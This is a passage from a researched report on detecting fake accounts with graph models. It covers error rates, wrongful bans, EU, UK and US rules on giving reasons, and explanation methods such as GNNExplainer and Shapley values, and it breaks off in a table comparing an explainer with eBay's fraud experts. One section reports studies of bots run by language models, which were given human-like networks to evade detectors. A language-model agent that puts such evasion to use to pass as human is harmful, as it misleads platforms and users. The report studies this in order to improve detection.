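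PromoGuardian also ran on the live platform for a week in November 2024. It detected about 37,500 fraudsters a day with a precision of 93%, which implies more than 2,500 wrong flags daily. But in this test the same risk rules decided who counted as a fraudster, and nobody confirmed the results by investigation, so the 93% measures only agreement with those rules. The distinction between fraudsters and customers is also unclear. Of the people involved in the fraud cases that Li and colleagues studied, 82% had made ordinary purchases in the previous month. Some were friends or relatives of an organiser and did not know they were breaking a rule.

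### Changes over time and between datasets

A model can also make mistakes when accounts no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained five graph models on Cresci-2015, a dataset of Twitter accounts, and tested them on TwiBot-20. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 70%. The same five models scored 96% to 97% in Feng and colleagues' tests, where both training and test accounts came from Cresci-2015. Qiao, Tang and colleagues' results also varied widely between runs. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, so two teams training the same model in the same way could get very different detectors.

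Qiao and colleagues then gave the same graph models better inputs. A language model summarised each account's posts, and a second model, trained on 13 datasets, turned the summaries and the account's profile details into numbers. Accuracy on TwiBot-20 rose to 79–80%. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra training data.

Some flags are wrong because the signs of a bot change. Qiao and colleagues found that bots in newer datasets post more about cryptocurrency and politics, and in a more aggressive and emotional tone. Hays and colleagues point out that if bots are very active in one dataset and people are very active in another, a model trained on the first can do worse than chance on the second.

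Models can struggle with unfamiliar communities even within one dataset. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided a Twitter dataset into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on others. Standard graph detectors generalised poorly, and the paper's own method improved average accuracy by only 1.71%. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on TwiBot-22 and found that BotRGCN, a graph model, generalised better than the other methods they tried. Graph models may therefore be the best available option but still lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar communities.

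All of these tests use Twitter data. Moving a detector to another platform could be harder, because a follow on Twitter is weaker evidence than a friendship on Facebook.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models have changed what bots look like, and two studies from 2026 tested older detectors against the new kind. Qiao and colleagues used Fox8-23, a set of bots driven by language models. Simple classifiers trained on profile data from earlier datasets had macro-F1 scores of 23% to 36%, worse than flipping a coin. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for bots and for people.

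In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained graph models on TwiBot-22 and tested them on 1,000 simulated bots run by a language model, mixed with 1,000 genuine accounts from TwiBot-20. Earlier simulated bots had few realistic ties, which made them easy for graph models to spot, so Bu and colleagues gave theirs a network that resembles a human one. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the three detectors they tested on bots both with and without these improvements.

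| Detector | TwiBot-22 | Bots without human-like ties | Bots with human-like ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 81.6 | 87.5 | 72.4 |
| RGT | 73.9 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| S-HGN | 76.7 | 86.4 | 70.7 |

Human-like ties lowered each detector's score by about 15 points. Kipf and Welling's simpler graph model scored lowest, at 61.9%, while guessing would give 50%. The drop from TwiBot-22 is less consistent, since RGT's score barely changed. The two test sets also contain different shares of bots, so the results are hard to compare.

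Accuracy counts missed bots and wrongly flagged people alike as errors, but the harm to users depends on which of the two increased. Even if only missed bots increased, users could be harmed indirectly, because a platform that lowers its threshold to catch more of these bots will also flag more innocent accounts.

Detectors designed for the new bots do much better. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile data, posting patterns and the output of tools that detect AI-written text, without a graph model. It was 98.5% accurate on Fox8-23 and 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24, a simulated set. These results deserve some caution because the genuine accounts in Fox8-23 came from older datasets, including ones from 2017 and 2018, so a detector might partly learn to recognise when and how researchers collected an account. Hays and colleagues found the same flaw elsewhere.

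Detectors can also use information that is harder to rewrite than text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared a text model with a model based on account history, such as age, follower counts and profile details, using 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. The history model had an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for the text model. When Katyal edited the bots' posts to look more human, the text model's AUC on a held-out sample fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history model was essentially unaffected.

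### Who gets wrongly flagged more often

There is little evidence on which groups of people are wrongly flagged more often, and most of it is indirect. Published tests of graph detectors rarely break errors down by language, country, age or ethnicity.

New users are plausibly one group that gets wrongly flagged. In Katyal's data, bot accounts were on average about 1,000 days younger than genuine accounts and had far fewer followers, and 60% of them had kept the default profile design, against 22% of genuine accounts. These traits also describe people who have just joined. But 46% of the genuine accounts were verified, which is far from typical of Twitter users, so the sample is weak evidence of how the model would treat ordinary newcomers.

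Annotators' political views could also make errors uneven. If annotators tend to label their opponents as bots, and most annotators lean the same way, a model trained on their labels could flag one side more often. None of the studies above measured the size of this effect in a trained detector. La Gatta and colleagues found that language affects how well people spot bots, but their results don't show whether speakers of some languages are wrongly flagged more often.

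The clearest measured case of wrong flags comes from Botometer, a widely used public tool that combines profile, text and network information but is not a graph neural network. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* found that Botometer classified 47% of members of the US Congress as bots before the figure dropped abruptly to 0.4% in May 2019. Even in May 2022, it gave the US president's official account a score of 3.8, high enough to count as a bot. Members of Congress are a small and unusual group whose accounts anyone can check, which made the error easy to find. Outsiders can't run the same test on most groups of users, because there is no public list to check against.

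## Why does a flagged person need a reason, and what must platforms give?

Outsiders caught Botometer's mistakes about members of Congress because the truth about those people was public. For most flags, the flagged person knows best whether the flag is right. They know who else uses their phone, whether a hacker took over the account and why they accepted a stranger's friend request. But this knowledge helps only if they also know what the platform thinks they did.

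### Explaining a score and justifying an action

An explanation of the model shows why an account's score was high. For account T in the four-account example, the explanation is that A and B supplied 0.425 of the 0.50 average. A justification of the action names the rule that T broke and gives the evidence. For example, the platform might write, "On 3 May this account sent 300 people the same link to a fake shop, which our spam rule forbids." T's owner can check this against their message history and reply, for instance, that somebody else was using the account that day.

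A platform can have an accurate explanation of why the model flagged an account without having a justification for suspending it, and vice versa. If the model flags T because of A and B, and a reviewer then finds the 300 messages in T's account, the platform can justify suspending T even though the model never saw the messages. If the reviewer finds nothing, the explanation is just as accurate, but the platform has no evidence that T broke a rule, and being connected to two suspicious accounts is a poor reason for a ban.

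Platform staff still need explanations, which show a reviewer where to look first and can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a follow that T never agreed to. Explanations are useful for this only if they match what the model computed, which is hard to verify.

### The argument for giving reasons

The case for reasons has four steps:

1. Flags are sometimes wrong.
2. A tie to a malicious account does not break any rule.
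3. Someone can find a wrong flag only by checking what it rests on.
4. So a platform should act against a person only on grounds that somebody can check.

Because malicious accounts are rare, even a model that seldom errs can flag many innocent people. Better models help, but they don't replace explaining flags to users.

A tie between accounts can sometimes be part of an offence, because platforms commonly forbid people to open a new account after a ban or to run a network of fake accounts. In these cases, the platform alleges that one person controls the linked accounts. This can be false, for example when the accounts belong to a brother and sister who share a tablet.

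A tie can also be good evidence without being an offence. If 90 out of every 100 accounts with T's pattern of ties are malicious, the platform might want to suspend all 100. But the ten innocent people have the same evidence against them as the other 90, and the platform can tell them apart only by looking at what each account did. How much that matters depends on the penalty. A score may be reason enough to show a CAPTCHA, which takes a genuine user a few seconds, but not to delete an account permanently. In *Fair Moderation Process*, the legal scholar Martin Husovec (2024) agrees "to a limited extent" that procedural rights should be strongest for measures such as account terminations and weaker for labels on sensitive content.

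The third step is too strong, because a platform can catch some errors without giving anyone a reason. Facebook let people flagged by Deep Entity Classification complete a challenge, and someone can pass, giving evidence that the account isn't automated, without learning why it was flagged. But passing can't clear a person of fraud, since real fraudsters can pass too. Platforms can also have reviewers check a random sample of flags to estimate how many are wrong, but this identifies innocent people only within the sample.

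The conclusion is also weaker than it seems. It requires only that somebody be able to check the grounds, and a reviewer employed by the platform would do. The reason to include the user is that they have evidence the reviewer lacks. When the platform's records show that T's account sent 300 spam messages, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether T sent them or was hacked until T responds.

### Objections

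#### Reasons teach evaders

Malicious users also read their notices, and a full explanation of a score would show them what to change. Two more ordinary friends would bring T below the threshold, so if a ring knew the formula, each member could add two ordinary friends.

A justification reveals much less. A spammer who reads that they sent 300 copies of a link learns nothing new about the model. Rings can also learn a lot without notices, by opening many accounts and seeing which survive. Some signals, such as the shared devices at Alipay, are expensive to avoid even when everyone knows about them.

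The objection that explanations help people evade detection is strongest for accounts that have not yet done anything. Suppose a platform finds 40 new accounts that were registered within an hour of each other and have never posted. The only evidence is what links them, and describing those links would show the owner what to do differently next time. The platform could still tell the owner that it believes one person runs all 40, and disclose its method only to an outside body for inspection. An innocent owner could then answer the allegation, though with less information.

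#### Naming ties exposes other people

If the platform tells T that it acted because of A and B, it also reveals that it suspects them. The suspicion may be wrong, and T may know them personally. Someone who reported T could face retaliation.

A platform can describe a tie without naming the person at the other end, as in "an account we removed for fraud regularly logs in from your phone". This protects that person less when there are few candidates. T has only three neighbours, so T could probably guess who it is. If the platform has evidence of T's own conduct, it can leave out ties altogether, which is another advantage of a justification over an explanation.

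#### Obvious spam needs no individual reason

This objection is plausible because platforms disable so many accounts. Meta disables billions every year, according to Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Nobody could write billions of letters, and scripts that register accounts in bulk would not read them.

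But software can fill in a notice from the same records it used to make the decision, so much of the extra cost lies in having people handle appeals. The objection is also circular, because it assumes that the platform is right that the account is spam. A genuine user mistaken for a spammer would then get no reason that could help them show the mistake. One compromise is to skip the notice for bulk removals but give the reasons to anyone who appeals.

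The replies to all three objections depend on giving different people different amounts of detail. For T, a workable division could look like this:

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether T broke a rule | T's messages and logins, the ties to A and B by name, and how much each tie added to the score |
| T | Whether to appeal, and with what evidence | The rule, the conduct and its date, the kind of tie if a tie is the ground, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal |
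| Auditor or dispute body | Whether the platform decides such cases properly | The full file for T or for a sample of cases, with thresholds and error rates |

### What European Union law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, comes closest to requiring justifications. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it suspends or terminates an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks the company's terms. Husovec reads "content" in these rules as covering behaviour too, so a suspension for running fake accounts should also require a statement.

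The statement must set out the measure and how long it lasts, the legal or contractual ground, and why the user's information falls under that ground. It must tell the user how the company used automation and how to challenge the decision. It must also give the "facts and circumstances relied on", in the wording of Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A statement that only tells the user "You broke our rules on inauthentic behaviour" falls short because it names a ground but gives no facts. "Our model gave you 0.73" is also inadequate because it doesn't connect the score to a rule.

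The words "relied on" in Article 17 matter for graph models. If a platform suspended T because of T's ties to A and B, those ties are the facts it relied on. Messages found a month later are not, even if they broke a rule. On a plain reading, Article 17 requires a justification that was also the actual reason for the decision.

The duty doesn't apply if the company has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the information is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The DSA's preamble describes such content as spread by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. This exception covers many of the accounts that fake-account detectors look for, but a network of fake accounts that spreads political messages isn't commercial, so it would fall outside the exception.

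Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform itself, free of charge, through a system that lets them provide enough detail and support. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. Article 20 has no exception for commercial spam, so a person whom the platform mistook for a spammer can complain even if they never received a reason. Very small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

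Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind the platform. Users can also go to court.

#### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model. Article 22 allows decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

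In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

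For T, such an explanation could be that the score would have been 0.42 without the tie to A, so the model would not have flagged T. But this also reveals something about A. The Court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This resembles the division of detail in the table.

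These rights cover a social media ban only if the decision is solely automated and affects the person significantly. A real review by a person takes the decision outside Article 22. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had met both conditions when its software made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who used it for his work, harder to find. A court might be less ready to find a significant effect on someone who rarely logs in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it.

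The EU's AI Act adds little for people whose accounts are flagged. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, but only for "high-risk" uses on a fixed list, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The list does not include finding fake accounts on social networks, though it does cover decisions about ending work relationships, such as a platform using a model to dismiss its couriers.

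### The United States and the United Kingdom

No US federal law gives banned users a general right to a reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, and courts have often dismissed complaints about bans under it. Florida and Texas each passed a law in 2021 that required large platforms to notify users and explain certain decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether those requirements were valid, though the majority treated a platform's choices about its main feeds as protected expression. Any right to reasons in the US therefore has to be reconciled with the platform's own free speech rights, a problem that doesn't arise in the same form under European law.

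American users mostly depend on companies' promises. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, notes that Meta has endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code on fairness in moderation. Users can cite the code to Meta but can't sue over it.

The United Kingdom is in between. Its Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to handle complaints from people they have banned over content they considered illegal, and it provides that the largest services may ban people only in line with their own terms. The Act requires nothing as detailed as Article 17's statement of reasons. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of GDPR Article 22 to permit most significant automated decisions, as long as the company informs the person and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

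### Reported bans and Meta's reply

The reports from 2026 describe people who received the name of a rule and little else. None of the reports identifies the kind of model involved, and there is no reason to assume it was a graph model.

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March Meta told her it would delete the accounts for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. It never named the post at fault, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Hanson runs the business from an EU country, so Article 17 should have entitled her to the facts behind the decision, and Article 21 to an outside review. Laetitia Van Ruymbeke of Toronto had neither right. Foran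 (2026) reports in *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* that she lost an account she had kept for 16 years and that nobody at Meta could tell her which post was responsible. A "Meta Pro Team" emailed her that Meta had acknowledged an error with the account, but that the decision was final.

A reason could have helped Athenia Rodney, who has spent 17 years running JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper stepped in. An identity check couldn't settle the matter, because the question was who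 had been using the accounts when the material appeared. If Meta had given her the date and the login, she could have addressed that question directly.

Meta disputes that its automation is worse than people. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the newer tools find 10% more violations than human moderators, with 13% fewer mistakes, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

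If those figures are right, more automation could mean fewer wrongful bans. But they are relative, so they don't show how many people Meta wrongly bans. The new tools would make 870 mistakes where human staff made 1,000, and 87,000 where staff made 100,000. The figures also don't separate account bans from post removals, though a wrongful ban harms a user far more. Older tools made the five bans, but that doesn't explain why the appeals failed. Notebookcheck notes that Meta said on 19 March that people would keep the lead on the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions.

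News stories about mistaken bans can't show how common they are, since reporters look for striking cases. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations and human review of appeals, so many users want both, but the petition doesn't measure how many bans are wrong.

### The Oversight Board's first decision on a disabled account

In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on whether Meta was right to disable an account. The decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third abused her with a sexual slur, and two others attacked politicians and a couple he accused of belonging to a religious minority. Meta disabled the account permanently in 2025 and later referred the case to the Board.

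The Board agreed with the ban. The account had almost reached the number of strikes, or recorded violations, at which Meta disables accounts automatically. Meta instead disabled it under a separate process for violations so serious that one is enough. The justification rests on public posts, which the Board could check without knowing how Meta's software works. Meta disabled his linked accounts too, including two that had carried posts about the journalist. Meta presumably disabled any that had not because he ran them, and a notice would need to state that kind of claim.

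The Board criticized Meta's process. Meta's rules on disabling accounts are spread over several pages, and some contradict each other. According to one page, a user may face a 30-day posting limit after five strikes, but according to another, it takes ten. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a permanent ban was a block on live broadcasting, which Meta had imposed on this account ten times. The journalist got a proper review only because she knew people at Meta.

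More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, largely from people who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said their appeals failed within moments. One commenter, in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, complained that Meta's notices link to a section of its rules without naming the post or message at fault. The commenters chose to write in, so their complaints don't show how often Meta makes mistakes, but they describe the same gap as the news reports.

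In response, the Board set out principles for all platforms. A company should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal, and whether automation or a government request played a part. Users should still be able to see the reasons after losing their account, and should be able to appeal in writing. The Board also warned against running an appeal through the same automated process with the same inputs, since the result is unlikely to change. An appeal against a graph model's decision therefore needs new information, such as T's account of how they know A and B.

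The list is weaker than Article 17 in that it calls for the rule and a record of past violations but doesn't expressly call for the evidence. It is also only guidance. The case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta, and it can't yet hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

### Are the European duties enforced?

German figures suggest that inadequate reasons are a common complaint. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025, according to its *Activity report 2025* (2026). In its announcement of the report, the regulator said that most were about inadequate reasons or hard-to-use tools for reporting illegal content (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It did not give separate numbers, and the complaints about reasons include disputes over single posts, so the share that came from suspended users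 is unknown.

Most of the complaints concerned very large platforms based in Ireland, which the German regulator can't supervise directly. It forwarded 237 complaints to its Irish counterpart in 2025, after translating each one into English and entering it by hand into a shared system. It opened 26 proceedings against companies it can supervise, mainly over reporting tools, statements of reasons and complaint systems. None led to a fine, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The total had reached 42 proceedings by May 2026, according to a presentation by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). The regulator had closed 14 of them because it found no breach or the company had fixed the problem.

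A more basic problem is that the dispute bodies often can't see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is a certified body that hears cases from people in the EU, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists suspended accounts among the disputes it accepts. GMX's *Meta 'repeatedly ignored independent disputes body' over cases of wrongly banned users* reports that the centre has assessed 4,600 cases of people who said Meta had wrongly banned them, and that Meta mostly did not reply. The centre found that in the vast majority of suspension disputes, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs for a review. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that this led to many default decisions in users' favour.

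A default decision means that the platform gave the reviewer nothing to judge, so a user can win one whether or not the ban was a mistake. The decision also doesn't bind Meta. Outside review can correct errors only if the platform has recorded a justification and gives it to the reviewer.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms itself, made a preliminary finding in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain their appeals or attach evidence. It has since made Meta's promised changes legally binding and given the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026). Users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*,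 2026).

These changes improve the appeal but not the notice. Hanson could have used a text box to say that her business was honest, but she would still have had to guess which post to defend. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, a group that has recorded more than 700 cases across Europe this year. She wants Meta to say who will examine the new evidence and how much of the work it will automate, and she wants deadlines for lifting unlawful suspensions. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Commission says that closing this part of the case is not a finding that Meta complies. But the Commission has no other case open against Meta over moderation and complaints.

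Meta also faces pressure to catch more fake accounts. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faulted the company for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A platform that lowers its threshold to catch more scammers will also flag more genuine advertisers. One of the Commission's suggested remedies, verifying who is behind each advertisement, carries less of this risk. Meta can state the reason "You have not confirmed your identity" in full without giving scammers useful information, and an honest advertiser can fix the problem.

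## How is an explanation of a graph model's decision produced?

The most direct way to find out which ties produced a score is to remove each tie in turn, run the model again and compare the new score with the original. In the four-account example, T has ties to A, B and C, and its score of 0.73 is just over the threshold of 0.70. Without the tie to A, T's average is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37, which gives a score of 0.42.

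| Tie removed | T's average | T's score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.73 | Yes |
| A | 0.37 | 0.42 | No |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| C | 0.63 | 0.91 | Yes |

The model flags T because of its ties to A and B, and removing either one would reverse the decision. "Without the tie to A, the model would not have flagged T" is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Removing the tie to C raises T's score, because C looks harmless and lowers the average.

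An explainer usually outputs an explanatory subgraph, the small set of ties and accounts that the decision depended on. For T, that would be the ties to A and B.

### Complications with deleting ties

A tie can be removed in more than one way. The table leaves it out altogether, so T's average has three values instead of four. Another way is to replace the missing message with zero and still divide by four. Without A, the score is then 0.22. Without C it is 0.68, which is lower than the original score, so C's tie now appears to support the flag even though C is the most innocent-looking account in the network. The sign of C's effect flips because zero is even less suspicious than C's value of 0.1. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, describe a compromise called GraphMask, which replaces each dropped message with a stand-in learned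 from data.

Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, trained a GNN on a public dataset of real Bitcoin wallets and transactions. To explain a decision about a wallet, their method deletes each tie within four steps of it, one at a time, and measures how much the model's loss rises. It keeps the ten ties whose deletion raises the loss most, provided they form a connected group.

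In one worked example, the model gave a wallet an 84% probability of fraud. With only the ten chosen ties, the probability was 89%, and with only six it was 96%. Nguyen and colleagues take the closeness of 84% and 89% as proof that the ten ties drove the decision. But the probability rose both times, as might be expected, because the method keeps only ties whose removal makes the prediction worse, so ties that point the other way tend to drop out. T's score likewise rises to 0.91 once C is removed. A reviewer who sees only the explanatory subgraph therefore sees a stronger case against T than the one the model computed.

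Deleting ties one at a time also misses ties that can substitute for one another. Suppose T had two more suspicious neighbours, D at 0.9 and E at 0.8. T's score would be 0.90, and no single deletion would bring it below 0.83. Each tie would seem to matter little, although together they are the whole reason for the flag. Deleting both A and D would lower the score to 0.68 and remove the flag.

Testing every combination of ties would solve this, but most explainers avoid that search because the number of combinations grows too quickly, from eight for T's three ties to about 10<sup>60</sup> for an account with 200.

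### GNNExplainer: learning which ties to keep

The best-known explainer is GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in *GNNExplainer*. It replaces the choice between keeping and deleting a tie with a dial that can stop anywhere in between:

1. Collect every tie that could have affected the account's score. For a two-round model, these are the ties within two steps.
2. Give each tie an adjustable number and convert it to a weight between 0 and 1. The set of weights is the mask.
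3. Run the trained model with each message multiplied by its tie's weight.
4. Adjust the mask to keep the model's original prediction likely while making the weights small. The model itself does not change.
5. Repeat many times, then drop the ties with low weights. The rest form the explanatory subgraph.

Step 4 minimises

$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_{u,v} \sigma(M_{uv})$$

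Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $A$ records the ties, $X$ holds the features, $M$ is the set of adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function that turns them into weights. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each tie by its weight. The first term is large when the masked network no longer supports the prediction. The second penalizes size, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Ying and colleagues add a term that pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and they learn a similar mask over the features.

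The penalty can affect who appears in the explanation. For T, the weights go into the weighted average that platforms can use for different kinds of tie. With $\lambda$ at 0.04, the total is 0.17 for keeping A and B, 0.24 for keeping only A, and 0.43 for keeping all three. The explanation is A and B because that total is the lowest. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, keeping only A gives 0.45 and keeping A and B gives 0.59, so B drops out, even though the model and T are the same. The designer of the explainer picks $\lambda$, and there is no correct value.

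Ying and colleagues point out that the formula also works with a target label other than the one the model predicted. If the target is "genuine", the procedure favours C, because T's score with that tie alone is 0.08. A reviewer might reasonably want both explanations, one for the case against T and one for the case in its favour.

To test GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues built networks where the correct explanations were known. In one, they attached 80 small house-shaped patterns to a random network and trained a GNN to recognise each node's position in a house. A good explanation of the GNN's decision about a node in a house should pick out that house. Across four such networks, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives, which used gradients or the model's own attention weights. For these tests, they set the size limit of the explanation to the true size of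 the pattern, which someone investigating a fraud ring would not know beforehand.

GNNExplainer also starts from scratch for every decision. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, measured about 0.3 seconds per explanation on small benchmark networks. At that rate, explaining 100,000 flags would take one graphics processor more than eight hours.

PGExplainer trains one small neural network to explain many decisions. As Kakkad and colleagues describe it, the method treats each tie as present with some probability, which the network supplies. The training goal is much the same as GNNExplainer's, to find ties that carry the information behind the model's predictions. Once trained, the network can score a new account's ties without further optimisation. However, because it learns what usually matters, it may overlook something peculiar to one account.

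### Shapley values: sharing out the score

A mask can't show direction, meaning whether a tie raised or lowered T's score. C's weight of 0 could mean that the tie is irrelevant or that it is evidence in T's favour. Shapley values do show direction. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the ties, and the winnings are the change in T's score.

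Start with T alone, at 0.12, and add the ties in some order. If A comes first, it raises the score to 0.82. B then raises it to 0.91, and C lowers it to 0.73. In the reverse order, C lowers the score to 0.08, B raises it to 0.42, and A raises it to 0.73. A's contribution is 0.70 in one order and 0.31 in the other. The Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

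where $N$ is the set of ties, $S$ is a group of ties already present and $v$ is the score the model gives with that group. The results are 0.44 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.18 for C. They add up to 0.61, exactly the gap between T's score alone and T's score with its ties. The drops from single deletions, at 0.31, 0.23 and −0.18, add up to only 0.36.

The number of groups doubles with each extra tie, so practical methods estimate Shapley values from a random sample of groups. SubgraphX, which Kakkad and colleagues also describe, uses the values to score whole groups of accounts. It starts from the full neighbourhood and prunes it step by step, mostly exploring the prunings that look promising. It produces a connected group of limited size, which is easier to examine than 200 separate numbers. SubgraphX doesn't cover features, so T's own behaviour would be missing from the explanation.

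### Gradients: how sensitive is the score?

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so they are quick to compute. For T, the gradient with respect to a tie's weight is 0.20 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.20 for C.

The explanation depends on how a method uses these numbers. Sensitivity analysis, one of the earliest gradient methods for GNNs, squares them, so A and C come out equally important and the reader can't tell which counted against T. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero, which removes C from the explanation.

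Gradients also fail when a score is close to its limit. For example, an account with no ties and a suspicion value of 0.9 scores 0.99. Its own behaviour is the only reason for the flag, but the curve is nearly flat at that score, so the gradient with respect to that behaviour is only 0.07. The same gradient is 0.49 for T, whose own behaviour contributes little to the flag. Kakkad and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the main weaknesses of gradient methods, and note more generally that sensitivity is not the same as importance.

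### Counterfactual explainers: the smallest change

GNNExplainer looks for ties that are enough to support a prediction. Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change that would overturn it. CF-GNNExplainer, for example, learns a table $P$ of zeros and ones and applies it to the network around the account:

$$\tilde{A}_v = P \odot A_v$$

Each zero deletes a tie. Training rewards deletions that change the prediction and penalises their number.

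For T, the two approaches give different explanations. GNNExplainer with a light penalty keeps both A and B. A counterfactual explainer could stop after deleting either one, and its explanation would then leave out the other. Some counterfactual methods can also add ties, and two more ordinary friends would undo the flag too. Looking for the smallest change doesn't determine which of these explanations T should receive.

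A counterfactual may also describe a change that T could not have made. If A is a stranger who follows T on a platform where follows don't require approval, "you would not have been flagged without A" is true but useless as advice. It may still help T appeal, because it shows how little the decision depended on T's own conduct.

The table compares what each method reports about T's three ties.

| Method | A | B | C |
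|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the tie is deleted | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.18 |
| GNNExplainer weight, light penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer weight, heavy penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.44 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Gradient with respect to the tie's weight | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

All of them rank A first or tied with C. They disagree about whether B and C belong in the explanation, even though the model has only four accounts and one feature.

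### xFraud: an explainer tested against eBay's experts

The most detailed comparison between an explainer and fraud experts comes from eBay. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs a GNN that scores transactions with a version of GNNExplainer. Its graph joins each transaction to its buyer, email address, shipping address and payment method, and the largest version has 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion ties. These are purchases rather than social media accounts, but reviewers face a similar problem. Rao and colleagues estimated that at a realistic fraud rate, with the system catching 10% of all fraud, one in three transactions sent to investigators would be fraudulent. Investigators would have to separate these from the innocent ones.

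Rao and colleagues picked 41 transactions at random from their test data, 18 of them fraudulent, and took the whole cluster of linked items around each one. The clusters had about 82 ties on average. Five experts rated the items' importance to the prediction as low, medium or high, with at least two rating each item. A tie's human score was the average of the ratings at its two ends. The researchers then ranked the ties by human score and by the explainer's weights, and counted how many ties appeared near the top of both lists.

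| Ranking method | Overlap in top 5 | Overlap in top 10 | Overlap in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 13% | 45% | 70% |
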